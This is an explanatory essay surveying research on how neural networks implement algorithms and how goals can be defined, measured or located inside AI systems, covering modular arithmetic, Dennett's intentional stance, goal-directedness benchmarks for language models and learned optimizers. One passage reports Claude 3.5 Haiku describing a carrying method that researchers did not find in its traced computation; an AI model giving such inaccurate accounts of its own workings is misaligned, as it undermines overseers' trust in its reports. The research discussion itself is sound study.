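
The experiments in a dispute about shuffling are even more similar. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, such as five cards, which have 120 possible orders. Multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other, and the result is also a permutation. Permutations with this multiplication and numbers with modular addition both form groups, which are sets with an operation that follows a few rules, including that every element can be undone.

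*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes an algorithm that works for any finite group. The network represents each element as a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. It multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and scores each possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, which gives the method that Nanda and colleagues described. In a network trained on permutations of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores.

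Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the hidden units check simple facts about the result, such as whether card 1 ends up in place 5. In a version of their example, the first permutation adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a unit's total, depending on which of the five places it moves card 1 to. The second adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which of the five places holds the card it moves to place 5. The total is zero only if these two places are the same, which means card 1 ends up in place 5. A unit gives the same output for a zero total as for a negative one, so the network also needs a unit with all the signs reversed. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any permutation of five cards.

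More than 99% of the hidden units in Stander and colleagues' networks showed some of this pattern, and most showed it almost perfectly. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one unit replace two, improved the loss. The matrix account does not predict this. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the single numbers that represent whether a permutation is even or odd. They also showed that counting shared facts produces scores much like those the matrix account predicts.

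Whether the hidden layer computes a matrix product is a factual question about the network. But *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) shows that both teams were right about much of what they saw. Each unit's input weights fit both the matrix pattern and the card pattern. Neither account fully explains how the units work together.

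In Wu and colleagues' account, the network learns a small set of vectors (arrows in a space of several dimensions) that the matrices only rearrange. Each unit compares two of these vectors, so a set of five requires 25 units. This explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The rarer set needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 units.

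Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. A program builds an idealised network from the account, then calculates how far the real network could differ from it. If the idealised network scores the right answer above every other by more than this difference, the real network must also be right. A good account should make the proof faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

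The program based on cards never guaranteed an accuracy above 0% for any of 100 trained networks. The program based on vectors guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and many of those networks lacked the proposed structure. A program can fail because its estimates are too cautious, so failure is weaker evidence than success. Wu and colleagues also repeated the sign and absolute-value experiments on a network to which the card account could not apply, and got results in the same direction, so those experiments do little to support the card account.

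### Addition in language models

Language models learn many tasks besides addition, and they may combine several methods to add. Even transformers trained only on addition can combine methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez in which transformers split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different algorithms for different digit positions.

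In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which records size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the models add using a version of the clock method. For 36 + 59, the inputs are at 6 and 9 on the circle that repeats every 10, and the sum is at 5, the last digit of 95. Interventions on the helix affected the models' answers as expected, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two inputs' helices into the helix for their sum.

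*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) had instead concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. A small share of hidden units accounted for most of the models' accuracy in arithmetic, and each of these units responded to a simple pattern. For 36 + 59, one unit might make answers in the nineties more likely, and another might do the same for answers that end in 5.

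Much of the difference between the two accounts is in their level of description. A unit that computes a wave repeating every 10 and then applies ReLU will respond to some last digits and not others, so it could appear in both accounts. The teams' one disagreement about the network itself is whether the units together compute the sum's position on the helix or only contribute separately to the scores of particular answers. This question remains open because of the step missing from the trigonometric account.

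*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), by Anthropic's interpretability team, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

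The model's explanation of how it adds differs from the researchers'. Both include adding 6 and 9, but the model's also includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find in the pathways they traced. The tracing uses a simplified replacement for parts of the model, so it may miss some of the computation. Still, the model's explanation is poor evidence of how it adds, since it could have learned the school method of carrying from human explanations without using it.

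### Predicting new answers and new learning

One proposal for settling such disputes is to judge a claim about an algorithm by whether it helps predict what the network does with new kinds of input, where quus and addition give different answers. Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They identified internal variables that causally affected a model's answers on several language tasks, then used those variables to predict whether the model would answer correctly on inputs unlike the original ones. These predictions were more reliable than ones based on internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

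For addition in language models, such a test could use longer numbers or sums embedded in ordinary text. A model that has only a collection of separate heuristics may do well in some ranges of numbers and badly in others. But the test cannot distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm when both networks answer every possible input correctly. In that case, researchers have to predict how damage will affect each network, as Zhong and colleagues did when they removed all but one circle.

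Researchers could also apply Morrison's test, which measures how quickly a network learns related functions, to modular addition. A network that adds on circles could learn to compute a + b + 1 by turning its output circles by one step, but a network that had memorised the sums for a modulus of 113 would have to change all 12,769 answers.

That task would not distinguish the clock method from the pizza method, since both could make the same change. Training the networks to report how far apart two numbers are might distinguish them. In the pizza method, the midpoint's distance from the centre already encodes this information, while the clock method discards it when computing the sum. A pizza network should learn the new task faster if Morrison is right, but the difference should be small if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that both kinds of network start from the same disc.

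## Goals read off from behaviour

Researchers who disagree about how a network adds still agree that it adds, but there is often less agreement about goals. Two people who watch the same program move through a maze may disagree about what its goal is, or whether it has one. Several definitions of a goal are meant to settle such questions using only what a system does or would do.

### The intentional stance

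The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system, and *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) applies them to chatbots. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the system will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires, works out what it ought to believe and want given its needs and what it can perceive, and predicts that it will act rationally on that basis. If a thirsty animal can see a pool and no predator, we expect it to go to the pool.

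Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be predictable in this way. If the intentional stance predicts a system reliably and in detail, and no other stance could feasibly do so, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Frankish calls this a shallow theory, because it allows any internal structure that produces the right behaviour. Deep theories identify beliefs and desires with internal states that cause the behaviour.

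Even a thermostat can qualify, because we can treat it as wanting to maintain a certain state and acting when it believes that the state is wrong. But Dennett added a principle of parsimony, which forbids attributing more than we need to predict behaviour. A thermostat cannot tell a room from a fish tank, so it has no beliefs about rooms. Frankish reports that Dennett described it as believing only that the something is too something.

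The intentional stance is more useful for complicated systems. A person playing against a chess computer can hardly predict its moves without treating it as wanting to capture particular pieces. Frankish makes a similar case for language models. The design stance predicts that a chatbot will give a suitable reply, but not which one. When Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and when he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. To predict the second answer, one has to interpret the input as a question and assume that the model does too. Frankish still concludes that language models have only a narrow range of mental states.

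### Utility functions that fit anything

Predictive success is a demanding standard, but it is easy to mistake it for mere fit. A policy is the rule by which a system's actions depend on its situation, and a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how good they are by some goal. Write π(s) for the action that a policy π takes in situation s. We can then define a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does:

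R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Any policy is optimal under a reward function that gives the highest reward to whatever action the policy takes in each situation. A rock, for example, is optimal under a reward for lying still. Every policy is also optimal under a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same value.

Neither function helps predict anything. The constant one is consistent with every action, and writing down R_π requires already knowing what the system does, just as labelling the states of Putnam's rock requires first recording them. An obvious remedy is to look for the simplest goal that fits the behaviour.

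### One policy, three readings

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that this remedy fails. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Because people make mistakes, these methods have to infer both a reward function R and a planner p. R plays the role of a utility function, while p turns reward functions into policies and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

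Suppose that a mouse always turns towards cheese. At least three pairs fit:

| Reading | What the planner does | Reward for turning towards cheese | Reward for turning away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Turns towards cheese whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

The mouse may love cheese, or hate it and always do what it likes least, or want nothing and have a fixed habit. Watching it in more mazes does not tell us which. If we knew that the mouse always acted optimally, observing it in a wide enough range of environments could reveal its reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. But whether it acts optimally is part of what we are trying to find out. All three readings still fit even if the observer knows the whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann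 assume.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each of the three pairs above takes only a short instruction to construct from the policy, so none of them is much more complex than the policy.
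3. The three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

The same reasoning applies to any sensible account of what someone wants. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the negative of whatever reward it receives, the new pair fits the behaviour equally well and is about as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is probably more complex than the three degenerate ones. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to specify how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone who already knew the sensible pair could design a language that gives it the shortest description.

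They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely, and that observers cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

The three readings predict the same behaviour as long as the policy stays the same, so a follower of Dennett could reply that there is no further fact about which is correct. But their predictions differ if someone improves the mouse's planner and leaves its reward function alone. A mouse that loves cheese would find it faster, while one that hates cheese would start to avoid it. So anyone who wants to know how a system will change as it becomes more capable has a reason to separate the readings.

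### Agents and devices

One response is to compare goals with rival explanations that do not mention them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat a system as an agent if we describe it by the goal it pursues, and as a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs. They then apply Bayes' rule, starting from equal odds:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d).

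Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over a set of possible devices. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The network that chose AlphaGo's moves is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

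Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four balloons, each a possible goal. The possible devices chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which allows 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, rules. Both the agent and device descriptions allowed for occasional deviations. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds of an agent rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when the triangle reached a distant balloon in 66 steps, although the shortest route took 36. Neither description fit random moves well, and the formula gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device.

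These probabilities depend on the lists of goals and devices. In another run, a triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another counted as a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but as an agent if they could switch. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also counted as a device, but avoiding walls was not on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective because it reflects what the observer already knows and can compute.

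If the devices include every possible program, some of them compute the best way to reach a goal and then follow it. Describing an agent as a device then adds only a fixed length to the description, so the two kinds of description are hard to tell apart. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against devices that contain a planner.

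### What the system would have done

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so the comparison might classify it as an agent. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

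Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. There is ice on the ground, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

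If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. Going left then gives the better chance, 0.7. A mouse that is after cheese should start going left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right.

The same method can distinguish ends from means. The experimenter can make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its final position. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

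This test avoids both trivial utility functions. A system that valued only its own actions would have no reason to change them when their effects changed, and neither would a system that was indifferent to everything. But the test does not rule out the anti-rational reading, because a mouse that hated cheese and always chose its worst option would also switch to the left. Kenton and colleagues exclude this reading by assuming that agents maximise their expected utility, the sort of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable.

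Kenton and colleagues are stricter than Dennett about thermostats. They count a system as an agent only if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a network to earn more reward. The training process would produce a different policy in a changed environment, but the trained network, with its weights fixed, generally would not adapt.

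For many networks, then, the definition places the goal partly in training, so we can't use it to tell whether the trained network has a goal of its own. A language model may be an exception, because even with fixed weights it can change what it does after reading in its prompt that an action now has a different effect.

The results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the causal model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as what the mouse values.

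### The gain over chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure of how consistently a system pursues a goal. The measure is how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random.

To apply it, we need to know what someone pursuing the goal imperfectly would do. For every level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the policy that achieves that level on average and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single choice, this policy takes action a with a probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the expected utility of the action. The number β represents how strongly the goal influences the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The score is the average of

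log₂ P_β(a) − log₂(1/n)

over the actions the system actually takes, where n is the number of actions available and β has whatever value makes the average highest.

Take a mouse that turns towards cheese 90% of the time, and let cheese be worth 1 and no cheese −1. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model gives turning towards the cheese a probability of e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β).
2. The best predictions come from matching the mouse's actual frequency, 0.9, which requires β ≈ 1.10.
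3. The average log probability is then 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47.
4. Random guessing gives log₂ ½ = −1, so the gain over chance is about 0.53 bits.

Each bit means the behaviour is twice as probable on this model as on random choice. If the mouse turns towards the cheese in nine of ten trials, its record is 2^5.3, or about 40, times as probable on this model. A mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per trial, one that always does so scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

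A mouse that turns away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because a negative β predicts its choices equally well. The measure reflects how unlikely the mouse's record with cheese is to be an accident, and almost always avoiding cheese is no accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance. This convention treats such a mouse as avoiding cheese, rather than as seeking it with an anti-rational planner.

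With a constant utility function, the gain is zero, because no action is better than another and the model's policy is random whatever β is. Utility functions that reward a system's own actions are still a problem, because allowing them gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the researcher choose target variables that exclude the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A researcher would have to measure goal-directedness towards something the text affects, such as users' opinions.

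When nobody knows what the goal might be, a program can search for the utility function over the target variables that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, the score for the true goal fell, because success was now weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The highest score over all utility functions stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area and so seemed to have a narrower goal. This kind of ambiguity also affects trained networks.

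The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a network's internal states might make it easier to solve this problem and to choose target variables.

### Language models stacking blocks

A mouse with no sense of smell might wander at random and score zero, however much it wanted cheese. Harding and Sharadin's distinction between lacking an ability and not trying applies here too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build it into their measure. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

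(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the model's capabilities allow − random result).

If random stacking gives towers 15 cm high on average, a model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds towers of 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

To find out what a model's abilities allow, Everitt and colleagues test those abilities on separate subtasks. In one task, the model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements have random errors of about 10% of the block's height. In the subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then adds errors as large as the model's to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is the best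 result the model's ability allows.

In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and in some cases build them one move at a time. In the building tasks, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on the measuring tasks were too close to 1 to be sure that they fell short of full use. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without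 them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

The scores were distinct from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they got lower scores. The models' ranking was similar across the four main tasks, and when Everitt and colleagues counted how often a model measured a single block or checked whether it rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests the measure captures something stable about a model, although all the tasks involved blocks. AI companies have since released much more capable models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

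The test measures effort towards the goal in the prompt, but developers may also have trained the model to keep its outputs short or finish quickly, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A model that measures each block once might be pursuing the stated goal half-heartedly, or fully pursuing a combination of accuracy and speed. These are two ways of dividing one policy into a planner and a reward function, and both are consistent with the score.

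In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues instead varied the environment. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move to a goal square in grids of different sizes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change how well the model did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

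By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the model adapted only partly, since picking up the key was no longer useful. We can't tell from its behaviour whether getting the key was one of its goals, or whether it misunderstood the task or was following a habit from its training text. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent observes everything relevant, maximises its utility and generalises perfectly, and if the experimenter can place it in any environment. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language models, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal states.

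### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Several of their examples modify MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every path is equally good at getting cheese and a mouse that wanders at random is as optimal as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, since a system would count as directed towards anything it cannot affect.

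MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when the goal is cheese and the grid contains none, zero is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour there is equally goal-directed. They are right, but this is not a problem for the score, because it measures evidence of a goal in bits, and every behaviour in that grid provides equally little.

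Rajcic and Søgaard add that the black hole case depends on how we model it, since turning left and turning right could lead to different states with the same utility. But the score is still zero if both turns have the same expected utility, because the model's policy is then random. The score changes only if we measure the mouse against a different goal. For example, a mouse that always turns left scores zero for reaching the black hole and 1 bit for being on the left.

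A harder case for the measure is a mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid. The mouse seems to want cheese, yet its measured goal-directedness toward getting cheese is zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept that goal-directedness is not necessarily absent just because there is no evidence of it. An experimenter who suspects that the mouse wants cheese can put some in another grid and watch what the mouse does.

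The example with two mice is more serious. Both mice can smell the cheese, and each takes the other's decision into account, so their decisions form a loop in the causal diagram, which MacDermott and colleagues' framework does not allow. If the mice are competing, one that sees the other move away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse would gain by changing its policy alone, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

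One reply is to treat the second mouse as part of the first mouse's environment. If the second mouse's policy stays fixed, we can calculate the first mouse's score in the usual way, but the result may not hold once the second mouse changes its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' framework suits this case better because it allows loops between the mice's policies, but it cannot separate agents with the same utility. If both mice benefit equally whichever one finds the cheese, the framework identifies them as a single agent.

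Dennett's own version of the stance needs no such computation. People predict the moves of chess computers by attributing goals to them, without solving chess. A measure that requires too much computation may therefore be a poor formal version of a practice that works. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

They claim more generally that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Much of this is correct, since the 0.53 bits depend on taking cheese as the target and random choice as the baseline. But once those are fixed, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, just as a circuit's voltages determine whether it computes AND under a given labelling. Frankish makes a similar point about Dennett, who called himself a "mild realist". Observers with different interests may pick out different patterns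 in a system's behaviour, and all of those patterns may be real.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings, but they would rather put systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observe what happens, without first deciding what goals the systems have. They admit that such a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI systems. An observer still needs some account of why a system acts as it does to predict its behaviour in situations the simulation left out.

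## Goals as states inside the network

GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour did not show whether the model picked up useless keys because it had a goal of collecting them, misunderstood the task or was following a habit. These explanations describe different processes inside the model, and a researcher who can read and change its activations might be able to tell them apart. The researcher first has to know what kind of internal state would count as a goal.

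### An internal search for high scores

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A planning program that predicts where each plan would lead and picks the best one is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. When a trained network is itself an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and calls the objective it uses its mesa-objective. The paper distinguishes this from the network's behavioural objective, which is the goal a perfect observer would infer from its actions.

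On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition very mechanistic and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative. Under the definition, whether a system has a goal depends on which algorithm it implements, so the problems with determining which algorithm a system implements also arise for goals. Three cases show which systems have goals under the definition.

An ordinary thermostat stores a target, such as 20°C, and turns the heater on whenever the room is colder. It doesn't search, because a fixed rule links each temperature to an action. A second thermostat could instead predict the temperature under each setting, one degree higher with the heater on and one degree lower with it off, and pick the setting that brings the room closer to 20°C. At 17°C it compares 18 with 16 and turns the heater on. Apart from a tie at exactly 20°C, the two devices always do the same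 thing, but only the second is an optimizer. If an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler and corrected the second device's predictions, it would leave the cooler off in a cold room, while an ordinary thermostat would turn it on.

A mouse that turns right out of habit is not an optimizer, even if the habit always leads to cheese. A large network could likewise have learned a good response to each of thousands of situations without comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues describe most organisms, including plants, as following rules of thumb that evolution selected. They count humans as optimizers, although it is doubtful that any part of the brain stores a single explicit objective.

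The third case is a planner whose objective is spread through its weights. It predicts where several routes lead and takes the best, but thousands of weights each contribute a little to the comparison. If "explicitly represented" means stored in a separate part, this network has no goal, even though it would find new routes to the same end as reliably as a planner that stores its objective separately. If it only means that the network favours some outcomes, the requirement excludes very little. A reasonable middle position is that the network must compute a score for each option, perhaps spread over many units, and that this score must determine the choice. An experimenter could test this by raising the score for a poor route and seeing whether the network takes it. The usual caution about flexible maps applies, because a map from the units to a score could create the score instead of finding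 it.

Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately concerned with the coherent pursuit of an objective, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it. A network might pursue an objective consistently through habit, without searching, while one that does search might apply different standards from one moment to the next.

### What representing a goal requires

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation pattern a representation. Philosophers usually ask for more. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

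1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to do its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Millière and Buckner explain how to test these criteria on a model that has to make verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers first train a probe to detect from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. They then remove that information and check whether the model starts choosing the wrong verbs. To test the third criterion, they take a sentence with a singular subject where the model wrongly chose a plural verb. If the probe detects a plural subject, and changing the activations to "singular" corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject.

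The third criterion also needs a standard of correctness. If both flies and bees activate a cell in a frog's brain, the cell might represent flies and sometimes be wrong, or represent "fly or bee" and always be right. Many philosophers appeal to the cell's function, which for a network could come from training. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the option of limiting representation to information in a usable format. If only linear decoding counts as usable, for example, the mistakes that even the best linear decoder makes may count as misrepresentations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the third criterion. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so the possibility of error does not belong in a test for representation. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation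 less general. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

All three criteria concern properties of inputs, so they fit beliefs better than goals. For a mouse looking for cheese, they might apply as follows:

| | Belief about where the cheese is | Goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state changes when the cheese moves | The state stays the same when the cheese moves, but differs when the mouse is after something else |
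| Use | Changing the state sends the mouse to another place to look for cheese | Changing the state makes the mouse look for something else, using the same map |
| Error | The state can indicate the left when the cheese is on the right | The mouse can fail to get cheese, but this does not make the goal incorrect |

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) draws a similar distinction. In general, a belief carries a lot of information about what an agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does.

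A goal that never changes is hard to find with a probe. A probe learns to distinguish cases, and a network that always pursues the same goal provides only one. Its goal could be fixed in the weights, with no activation that varies with it. To use a probe, researchers need either a network that pursues different goals at different times or several networks with different goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried the second approach with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained to sort points into two classes on one of two tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about goals in general, because the networks only classified points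 and had no outcome to bring about. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the probes' own limitations may explain the failure. But the experiment does show that differences in what networks do can be hard to read from their raw weights.

### The maze network's cheese signal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network with 3.5 million weights that had been trained to reach cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

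The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 whose positive activations followed the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The swap changed the network's most likely move at a chosen junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% figure need not be close to 100%, because the same move is often best for two cheese locations. The 11% figure suggests that the channels also carry some other information that affects the choice.

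Mini and colleagues then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and averaged the probabilities of the steps on the direct route to each square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

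The channels that Mini and colleagues describe as representing a goal behave more like a belief about where the cheese is. Their signal changes when the cheese moves, affects the network's choices, and can be wrong, as it is after an edit. The network also treats a false signal much as it treats real cheese. It sometimes ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner, and it may also ignore a signal taken from a maze where the cheese was far from that corner. If the edit had given the network the goal of reaching the signalled location, we would expect it to go there more consistently.

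The experiment therefore shows that the network tracks information about the cheese and uses it. An edit would be evidence of a goal state if it made the network ignore the cheese and head for the corner, or look for some other object, while its information about the cheese stayed accurate. Using three distances, Mini and colleagues could predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner with 82.4% accuracy in about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. They take this to mean that the network has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. The same pattern could come from a habit of moving towards nearby cheese and otherwise towards the top right, and they did not look for an internal search that would distinguish the two explanations.

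### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move would do. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Networks of this kind play better with extra time to compute, as a planner would, but a network that relied on elaborate habits might also improve.

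Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They tested these conditions in order:

1. They trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. Other probes read the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
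2. They examined how the decoded directions changed as the network computed.
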